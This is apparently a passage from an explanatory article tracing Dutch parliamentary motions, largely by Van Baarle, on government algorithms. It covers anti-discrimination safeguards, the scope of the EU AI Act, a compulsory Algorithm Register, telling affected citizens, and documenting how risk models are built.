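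A companion motion, *Motie van de leden Van Baarle en Kathmann* (2023), dealt with algorithms that public bodies buy from outside. Van Baarle and Kathmann complained that the cabinet had no overview of these algorithms and so did not know how their makers had developed them. They asked for model contracts with safeguards against discrimination. A contract can give an agency the right to inspect a finished product it has bought, which it may otherwise lack. The House rejected this motion too, and D66 did not support it, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2023). A year later, a government working group was nevertheless drafting conditions for buying AI and algorithms.

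Van Huffelen declared the 2022 motion settled on 9 April 2024. In her letter for the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, she wrote that the Netherlands had pressed for explicit provisions against discrimination during the AI Act negotiations. The final text obliged providers of high-risk AI systems to test for and reduce bias. She was also working on the framework for public bodies, which she described as a practical overview of existing norms rather than a new law.

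Her answer fits another motion better. On the day the House asked for a Dutch bill, it also adopted a motion by Van Baarle asking the government to work for concrete anti-discrimination provisions in EU regulations. Dutch efforts in Brussels were what that motion requested.

### How much the AI Act covers

In its May 2024 paper, Amnesty International argued that the government was wrong to dismiss the motion. It said the AI Act contains safeguards but does not apply to every system, and would not have covered DUO's discriminatory algorithm.

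Whether the AI Act covers a risk profile depends largely on whether the profile counts as AI. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Suppose officials decide, from experience, that young applicants get two points and people who have recently moved get three. The computer adds up the points but infers nothing, so the Act doesn't cover this profile. It would cover the profile if a model worked out the points from records of past fraud, even if applicants got the same scores and inspections.

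Most of the Act's safeguards apply only if a system that meets the definition is also high-risk. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Van Huffelen could fairly point out that many of the listed applications are used by government. For a self-learning system that decides who receives welfare, the Act provides much of what the motion asked for, and it also binds private developers.

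Fraud checks are harder to classify. A profile selects students for a home visit, but an official then decides whether they keep their grant. A lawyer could argue either that the selection is the first step in assessing eligibility or that it only determines where inspectors go. Amnesty's claim about DUO is therefore strongest if the agency's staff set the scores themselves. If a model learned them from data, the outcome would be debatable.

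Amnesty's general objection does not depend on DUO, however, because the government had already conceded the point. In July 2023 Van Huffelen told the House that the Algorithm Register needed extra rules for some simpler systems because they would fall outside the Act and such systems had led to discrimination in the past. She added that the Act left little room for extra national registration duties on providers, but that countries could impose them on systems outside its scope. By the same reasoning, a Dutch law could have required safeguards for those systems.

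Her framework includes norms for simple systems that carry a high risk of discrimination, but equal treatment law already applied when the tax authority and DUO selected people unlawfully. The motion was meant to make organisations take specific precautions before anyone was harmed, which her overview of existing norms does not require. The Act, as adopted in 2024, also gives public authorities until August 2030 to bring high-risk systems they already use into compliance.

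Amnesty wanted the Dutch legislature to introduce precisely defined powers to carry out checks, a compulsory human rights test, regular public accounting and systematic supervision. It also wanted agencies to stop using a profile as soon as they suspected discrimination, and to make random checks the norm. It criticised the government's reliance on complaints procedures, which leave victims to correct the state's mistakes after the damage is done.

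### Proposals after the AI Act

Two days after Amnesty's paper, DENK tried to strengthen how the Netherlands would apply the Act. In *Motie van de leden Ergin en Van Baarle*, Ergin and Van Baarle (2024) asked for a central Dutch quality mark for the use of high-risk algorithms, which regulators would set and the AP would coordinate. Before the vote, they dropped the separate Dutch mark and asked instead for sector-specific guidance on the AI Act's mark, so that all regulators would use the same terms. The guidance requested in *Gewijzigde motie van de leden Ergin en Van Baarle* (Ergin and Van Baarle, 2024) would include practical safeguards against discrimination in design, use and monitoring.

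The milder text failed too. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek* (2024) shows that D66 and the CDA supported it, while the VVD, NSC, the ChristenUnie, BBB and the PVV were among those against. On the same day, another motion by Ergin and Van Baarle, which asked the government to encourage research into the effects of digital systems, passed with votes from the VVD, NSC and the ChristenUnie. Guidance on the AI Act would in any case not have affected profiles that fall outside the Act.

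Van Baarle made more progress with a plan for what should happen after an agency discovers discrimination. In a motion, he asked for a protocol covering informing the people affected, an external investigation of the consequences, possible sanctions for those responsible and safeguards for the future. He deferred the motion, and Van Huffelen told the House in February 2023 that she considered such a protocol important. A year later she had discussed a first outline with public bodies and planned to add the protocol to her framework. When she described it, she emphasised informing people and repairing the damage, and did not mention sanctions.

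The disagreement over compulsory checks continued in June 2026, when Van Baarle proposed a motion asking the government to make a discrimination test compulsory for public services and to repeat a similar test of policy processes periodically. Neither test is specifically about algorithms. D66, the CDA and the VVD voted against the motion, and it failed. According to the Tweede Kamer, the same three parties helped to pass a motion in which Bamenga asked the government to aim for as many public organisations as possible to use the discrimination test for public services.

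## What did he want the government to disclose about its algorithms?

Van Baarle wanted a public list of the algorithms that government bodies use, a notice to people whose cases an algorithm had affected, and a written record of why officials built a risk model the way they did. Journalists and councillors can search a list without knowing of any victim. A notice reaches affected people who may never think to check the list. The record can stay inside the agency, but investigators will need it years later. The House rejected his proposal for a compulsory list, asked only for a study of notifying affected people, and adopted his proposal for a written record with two parties voting against.

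### A compulsory register

In *Motie van het lid Dassen c.s*, Dassen, Leijten and colleagues (2021) asked the government to make the Algorithm Register, which it had announced but not yet opened, compulsory for public bodies. Laurens Dassen led the pro-European party Volt, and Van Baarle was one of his six co-signatories. They argued that people could better check decisions about themselves if they knew how an algorithm had contributed. Sixteen months later, Kathmann asked how the government could do justice to this motion as soon as possible, which suggests that the House had adopted it. By then the register was online, but no one had to use it.

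The register held 109 algorithms when a House committee discussed it on 15 February 2023. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), Bouchallikh pointed out that central government had registered fewer than 30 of them. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and policy, knew of at least 86 in the ministries. Some of the missing algorithms were used to detect fraud. Evert Jan Slootweg of the CDA added that many entries did not clearly describe how the agency used the algorithm.

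Van Baarle first asked how many government algorithms made decisions automatically and whether any of them learned by themselves. Van Huffelen could not say. She preferred to keep track of the high-risk ones, she said, because traffic lights and speed cameras also run on algorithms. Van Baarle then asked what "high risk" meant and how many of those there were. She described them as systems that process personal data and could endanger fundamental rights, health or safety, such as those that help decide who gets a benefit or whom to check. He found this arbitrary because it did not settle when a risk to fundamental rights exists. He repeated both questions but got neither an exact definition nor a number.

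The ministries had nearly finished their search for discriminatory algorithms, but Van Baarle did not see how anyone could trust the result without knowing how many high-risk algorithms there were. Van Huffelen replied that he was confusing two exercises. The search concerned discrimination and misuse of data, while the draft AI Act's definition of high risk also covered other harms. That explains why the two counts might differ, but it does not answer his concern, because a ministry can report how many algorithms it has examined without knowing how many it has overlooked.

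Six weeks later he turned both questions into a motion with Kathmann. They asked the government to adopt a concrete definition of high-risk algorithms, list all those in use within government and enter them in the register. In a second motion, they asked it to make public bodies register all their high-risk algorithms before the end of 2023, whatever the AI Act turned out to require. They noted that the ministries had reported 86 algorithms to the Court of Audit, while the register contained only 28.

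The 28 must be for central government alone, since the whole register already held 109 algorithms in February. The 86 were not a count of high-risk algorithms. But the comparison shows that the ministries had left out of the register at least 58 algorithms that they had already described to an auditor.

The House (Tweede Kamer) rejected both motions by 97 votes to 53 on 4 April 2023, with the same parties in favour each time. It records votes by party, so these totals come from the size of each group. The Socialist Party (9), Labour (9), GroenLinks (8), the Party for the Animals (6), Forum for Democracy (5), DENK (3), JA21 (3), the Van Haga group (3), Volt (2), BBB (1), BIJ1 (1) and three independents voted in favour. The VVD (34), D66 (24), the PVV (17), the CDA (14), the ChristenUnie (5) and the SGP (3) voted against.

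Van Baarle and Kathmann's proposal would have passed by 77 to 73 if D66, which had 24 seats, had voted for it. In the February debate, Dekker-Abdulaziz had said that her party, D66, would rather simply oblige the government to use the register. The House adopted a proposal by Dekker-Abdulaziz eleven weeks after D66 voted against Van Baarle and Kathmann's.

Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) asked the government to enter all new high-risk central government algorithms in the register and to subject them to the human rights assessment, the IAMA. Every ministry would also report each year on its progress in registering new and existing algorithms. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Jaarverslagen en slotwetten BZK, EZK en JenV 2022 inzake digitalisering* (2023) shows that the VVD, the CDA, the ChristenUnie and the SGP now voted in favour, as did DENK. JA21, Forum for Democracy and the Van Haga group had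 supported the broader duty in April but opposed this one, possibly because of the human rights assessment.

Van Baarle and Kathmann's motion covered old and new algorithms at every public body, including municipalities, and set a deadline. Dekker-Abdulaziz's motion covered only new algorithms in central government. Hers was much easier to carry out because a cabinet can instruct its own ministries. Van Huffelen had told the committee that she could not require all municipalities to fill the register, and a law requiring it could hardly have been ready by the end of the year.

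The narrower text exempted algorithms already in use. DUO, for example, would not have had to register its long-running student profile. Dekker-Abdulaziz's motion also used the term "high-risk" without defining it.

On the day it rejected the compulsory register, the House passed a motion by Leijten asking the government to end the register's blanket exemption for law enforcement algorithms. An agency would be able to keep an algorithm secret only if it gave reasons and let the regulator inspect it. DENK, D66 and even the PVV voted in favour.

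### A thousand entries and no legal duty

In the February debate, Van Huffelen wanted central government to fill its part of the register by the end of 2023. That July, the government promised to have all its high-risk algorithms in the register in 2025, according to notes by Jesse Six Dijkstra, who was a member for NSC, and Kathmann to the draft initiative bill *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*.

The register had 675 entries on 1 January 2025 and about 1,000 by 9 September. That day, Eddie van Marum, then the responsible state secretary at the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, answered a question from the House about a statutory duty. He wrote in his letter that he did not consider one appropriate for the time being.

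Van Marum thought other measures were already making public bodies handle algorithms more responsibly, though he did not argue that compulsory registration would be wrong in principle. He wanted to build on the Algorithm Framework, the government's overview of existing norms. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties planned to turn the framework into norms that an independent IT auditor could check. A municipality's board, for example, would then present the auditor's statement to the elected council, and regulators could build on it too. He had also asked central government's audit service to examine whether the register's entries were good and complete.

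An audit could reveal more than a duty to register, because an agency can meet that duty by posting a few vague lines. But in September 2025 these audits were still only planned, and a council can only ask about an algorithm it knows exists. The register's growth didn't show that it was complete either, because without the total Van Baarle had asked for in 2023, nobody could tell whether 1,000 entries covered most of the government's algorithms or a small part of them.

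The register had some large gaps. In June 2025 the Ministerie van Klimaat en Groene Groei's *Brief van de minister van Klimaat en Groene Groei* (2025) reported that it contained no algorithms from organisations under the ministry. Another ministry told the Tweede Kamer that registration takes staff and expertise, which many agencies also need to modernise their computer systems. This is a better reason to give agencies time or money than to leave registration voluntary, since a busy agency will put off voluntary work first.

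The government came to distinguish high-risk AI systems, as the AI Act defines them, from a wider category of "impactful" algorithms. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann report that fourteen ministries identified 273 impactful algorithms, of which 13 were high-risk AI systems under the Act. A duty to register "all high-risk algorithms" could therefore cover all 273 or only those 13, depending on how the disputed term was defined. In February 2025 the House asked ministries to register the impactful algorithms too, including those used for risk profiling.

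Michiel van Nispen of the Socialist Party thought the government had still not done this three months later. In *Motie van het lid Van Nispen* (2025), he asked it to publish every algorithm that might involve risk profiling. The government accepted the aim but said an agency may leave out sensitive indicators, or the whole algorithm, if it can justify this. It told the Tweede Kamer that fraudsters might change their behaviour if they knew which indicators a profile used.

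This objection has some force for indicators people can easily change, such as the date they file a form, but very little for birthplace or age. An agency could publish those indicators without helping anyone evade a check, and they matter most for discrimination.

In October 2026, the local government news site Gemeente.nu reported in *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* that entries in the register were still incomplete and that the Algorithm Framework was often unknown and too complex. It also called algorithms bought from outside a blind spot, a complaint similar to Van Baarle's in 2023.

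Van Marum promised to report before the end of 2026 on whether human rights assessments would become more binding for certain types of algorithm. His ministry encouraged public bodies to publish these assessments in the register. The AI Act's own compulsory test for high-risk systems applies only from December 2027, according to *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026).

### Telling the person concerned

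The Awb, the act that governs administrative decisions, requires the government to give citizens the reasons for a decision they receive, whether a person or a computer produced the decision. But this duty does not expressly require an agency to mention that it used an algorithm.

In January 2023, while the government was revising the Awb, Van Baarle asked it to change the duty to give reasons so that every decision would state whether it was based on an algorithm or on risk profiling. Five days later he softened the request. *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Van Baarle* (Van Baarle, 2023) asks the government to investigate how it could change the duty in this way. The amended motion passed with the support of all four governing parties, and *Stemmingen moties Staat van de rechtsstaat* (Tweede Kamer, 2023) lists only JA21, the PVV, Forum for Democracy and the Van Haga group as voting against.

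A hypothetical case shows what the rule could change. A municipality uses a risk profile to rank 4,000 people on welfare and sends inspectors to the 200 with the highest scores. One of the 200 is a woman whose brother has been staying with her. The inspector concludes that they share a household, and the municipality reduces her benefit. Her letter states this finding, cites the law and gives her six weeks to object, but it doesn't mention the risk profile, so she may well assume that a neighbour reported her.

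Under Van Baarle's original proposal, the letter would also have to say that the municipality had used a risk profile. The woman could then ask which traits had raised her score. If one of them was being born abroad, she could complain about discrimination as well as dispute whether her brother lived with her. She could not tell from the letter whether the municipality selected people born abroad more often, because that takes figures about the whole group, but she would have a reason to ask for those figures.

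However, the words "based on" could cause disputes, because the municipality might argue that it based its decision on the inspector's findings and used the profile only to choose whom to visit. The government's discussion paper, *Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht*, uses a distinction from the Council of State to describe a range of algorithms, from those that determine a decision without human involvement to those that find patterns or make predictions for officials to investigate further, which may or may not lead to a decision. Risk profiles are usually of the latter kind. Van Baarle named risk profiling separately, so he clearly meant to include it, but a law would need more precise wording.

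Even precise wording would miss many of the people a profile affects. If an inspector visits someone and finds nothing wrong, the municipality may have no decision to send, and so no letter in which to mention the profile. A discriminatory profile harms these innocent people too. In February 2025, Kathmann and Six Dijkstra addressed this gap when they tabled a revised version of their motion on informing citizens about automated risk selection itself, according to the Tweede Kamer.

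Slootweg's more general motion of April 2023, which the House adopted unanimously, had asked that all public bodies tell residents within two years which personal data and algorithms they use for decisions. A municipality could do this with a page on its website, whereas Van Baarle wanted the information in the decision itself. A website is cheaper and can explain more, but the woman in the example would have to suspect that an algorithm had been used before she went looking.

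State secretary Van Huffelen had seemed ready to legislate. In the February 2023 debate, Marieke Koekkoek of Volt asked what had become of Van Baarle's motion, and Van Huffelen answered that the revised Awb would do exactly what the motion requested. Agencies would also have to make clear which data they had used and where it came from.

The bill went out for public consultation in 2024 without such a rule. Van Baarle's motion had asked how to change the duty to give reasons, but the government put its questions about algorithms in the separate discussion paper, where it went back to asking whether the Awb needed new norms at all.

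In July 2025 the cabinet discussed the sixteen consultation responses in the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Analyse opbrengst internetconsultatie reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Awb* (2025). Many respondents wanted more openness about the role of algorithms in individual decisions. A group of legal scholars around Anne Meuwese proposed a new provision in article 3:46 of the Awb that would require an agency using an algorithm to explain in understandable language which data and decision rules it had used. This goes further than Van Baarle's motion, which would have required only a statement that an algorithm played a part. The association of Dutch municipalities asked for clear limits because it did not want public bodies and judges to have to work out vague norms.

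The cabinet agreed that existing law fell short. The transparency rules in European privacy law and the AI Act do not cover every algorithmic decision, and the Awb's norms were not designed with algorithms in mind. But the cabinet did not propose a legal text. It announced meetings with agencies, courts and legal aid providers, and research into what citizens want to know. One option was to put a short explanation in the decision and the rest online. The cabinet also wondered whether the rules should differ between fully automated decisions and algorithms that only select people for a check.

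These are reasonable questions, and a badly designed notice could become a standard sentence that nobody reads. But two and a half years after the House adopted the motion, the cabinet was still investigating. It also confirmed that the pending Awb bill, though it amends the duty to give reasons, would not include a transparency duty for algorithms.

In January 2025, Van Baarle had tried to protect that bill with a motion asking the government to secure the money to carry it out. The House rejected the motion, with all four parties then in government (PVV, VVD, NSC and BBB) voting against. Passing it would not have advanced the notice, because the bill did not include it.

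### Recording why a model looks the way it does

The parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy could not find out how officials had arrived at their risk models. In response, Van Baarle introduced a motion on 15 January 2025 with Jimmy Dijk of the Socialist Party and Ines Kostić of the Party for the Animals. They asked the government to make it fixed policy that officials document, for every new risk model, which decision and arguments led to it, why they included each indicator, and what safeguards they put in place.

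Such a record would provide evidence that the data cannot. If a profile uses postcodes, a note from when officials chose that indicator could help a judge or regulator tell whether they meant it to stand in for origin. Officials might record a respectable reason and hide the real one, but they would at least have to commit to an explanation before anyone complained.

The House adopted the motion on 21 January. Only JA21 and the PVV voted against, according to the Tweede Kamer, so three of the four governing parties supported it. The motion left agencies free to choose their indicators and did not require them to publish anything. That freedom probably mattered to the VVD, which voted the same day against a motion by NSC leader Pieter Omtzigt and Six Dijkstra for a scientific standard with enforceable requirements that models and algorithms be public and traceable. The House adopted that motion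 as well.

The government does not appear to have turned Van Baarle's request into a rule of its own. Van Marum's letter of September 2025 refers to several motions on algorithms but not to this one. Van Marum's plan for auditable norms comes closest to the request, since an auditor would need documents to check, but he did not say that agencies would have to record why they had chosen each indicator. The House had also not received a concrete plan for Omtzigt's scientific standard, according to Six Dijkstra and Kathmann. Their draft bill would require agencies to test risk-profiling algorithms for discrimination, publish the results in the Algorithm Register and mention them in letters to citizens.
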